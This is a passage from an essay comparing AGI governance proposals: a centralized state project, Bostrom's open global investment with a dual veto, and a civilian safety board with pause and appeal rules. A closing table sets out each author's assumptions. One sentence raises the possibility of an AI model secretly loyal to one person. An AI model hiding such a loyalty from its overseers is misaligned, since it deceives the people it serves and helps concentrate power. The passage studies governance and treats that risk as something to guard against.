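Forethought is also unsure about Aschenbrenner's argument on theft. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defenses were ready. The government could instead require or provide strong security at several companies.

Forethought argues against a single AGI project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the skill to expose wrongdoing, such as a model secretly loyal to one person. It would also work more closely with the president than separate companies would. Careful designers could build in checks on its power, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The main counterargument is that power may become concentrated anyway if one company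 gets far enough ahead. Forethought accepts that centralizing would do less additional harm in that case.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which would operate under government rules. The host government could block a release or halt development, but would promise not to seize the companies. Some data centers might be placed abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom considers this model fairly close to the existing system and sees it as a reason to resist nationalization.

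He argues that it would also be fairer. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American state project would leave out the other 95.8 percent. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts the state project at about 0.96, even if all Americans shared in it equally, and worldwide stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and neither measures safety.

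Bostrom's "dual veto" is the more interesting feature for safety. Both the company and the government would have to agree before anything went ahead. As with Landau's duplicate teams, the second check helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first's, so it would add little if the government relied on the company's tests. The company must also be able to withstand the government's anger when it uses its veto, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a refusal can hurt a company.

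Wide ownership might make it harder to pause training. Bostrom wants powerful people to hold shares so that they will oppose nationalization, but the same people would lose money if a government halted training for safety reasons. His general reply to critics is that his proposal should be compared with other realistic options, and that the host government would keep its legal power to stop the work. An official would still have to use that power against the interests of a great many shareholders.

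### Rules for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make centralized AGI development safer if the government pursues it, without saying whether it should. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with binding legal authority from Congress. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before and after the main training run, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe.

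Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any technical employee could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, using a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous. Urgent warnings would go directly to the president and the project's leaders through a system modeled on an intelligence alert system set up in 1959, which cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

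She sees one advantage in centralization: the project could set a single standard for pausing without fearing that a less careful American company would overtake it. She expects that fear of a foreign rival would still tempt the project to accept some risk. She also doubts that anyone can yet prove a very advanced model safe, so she thinks pauses would probably be necessary.

Forethought asks what would stop a powerful project from ignoring such checks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a guide for choosing members, gives some reason for concern, since the Energy Department has refused it information and presidents have left its seats empty. But if the law forbids the next step without the approval of her proposed board, an empty board stops the project, so the president has a strong reason to appoint members. Still, he might appoint people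 who always say yes, and a frightened Congress could remove the requirement.

### The people in charge

Bostrom doubts that rules could keep up if AI improved very quickly. He compares the situation to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their judgment. He writes that the faster events move, the more depends on the "values and competence" of the people in key positions. He also doubts that academic research on corruption could show whether companies or governments deserve more trust. The choice may ultimately depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to run each kind of project.

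He may be right about the final months before AGI, but his point is hard to use when choosing an institution years earlier, because nobody in 2026 knows who will be president or chief executive in those months. Incentives also affect who is put in charge. A president who wants a success before an election will probably not choose the most cautious director, and investors may not choose the most cautious chief executive.

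### Facts and values

The writers' cases depend on different views of officials and companies:

| Argument | Officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness* | Often clumsy, but tested institutions restrain them | Careless about theft and likely to race |
| Ackerman | Would use the companies for the public | Owners are dishonest and answer to nobody |
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Can attract committed staff and accept oversight | Neglect public goods and exploit dependence |
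| Thierer for the R Street Institute | Choose winners badly | Learn through competition |
| Sacks, quoted by Ma | Would use AI against opponents | Safer when separate from the state |
| Ball | Vulnerable to lobbying and slow to adopt technology | Will accept oversight in return for legal protection |
| Forethought | Could abandon checks once they had enough power | Can expose each other's misconduct |
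| Bostrom | Tempted to seize a successful company | Seek profit, but shareholders also have other interests |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Would obey a board with legal authority | Competition weakens their safety promises |

Most of these are claims about behavior, and some would be fairly easy to test. The government could test Aschenbrenner's claim about theft by hiring specialists to attack the companies' defenses, and Lockwood's claim by offering researchers jobs and counting how many accept and stay. Forethought's prediction about China is much harder to check before the United States centralizes, and Sacks's fear might come true only after it was too late to reverse the decision.

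Other premises are value judgments. Suppose a state laboratory had a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a private one had a 2 percent chance. Someone who still preferred the state laboratory, because elected leaders should control such a powerful technology, would be valuing democratic authority for its own sake, but someone who wanted elected control only because it seemed safer should now prefer the private laboratory.

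Bostrom's population figures raise the question of whose authority counts, since foreigners would share the danger but have no vote. Ackerman and Thierer disagree about how much respect private property deserves. Forethought asks whether a better chance of beating China would justify a higher risk of dictatorship at home, a question no experiment could answer.

Voters can't exercise democratic authority over a laboratory if they don't know what it is doing, so the democratic argument for state control is much weaker for a secret project than for an open one.
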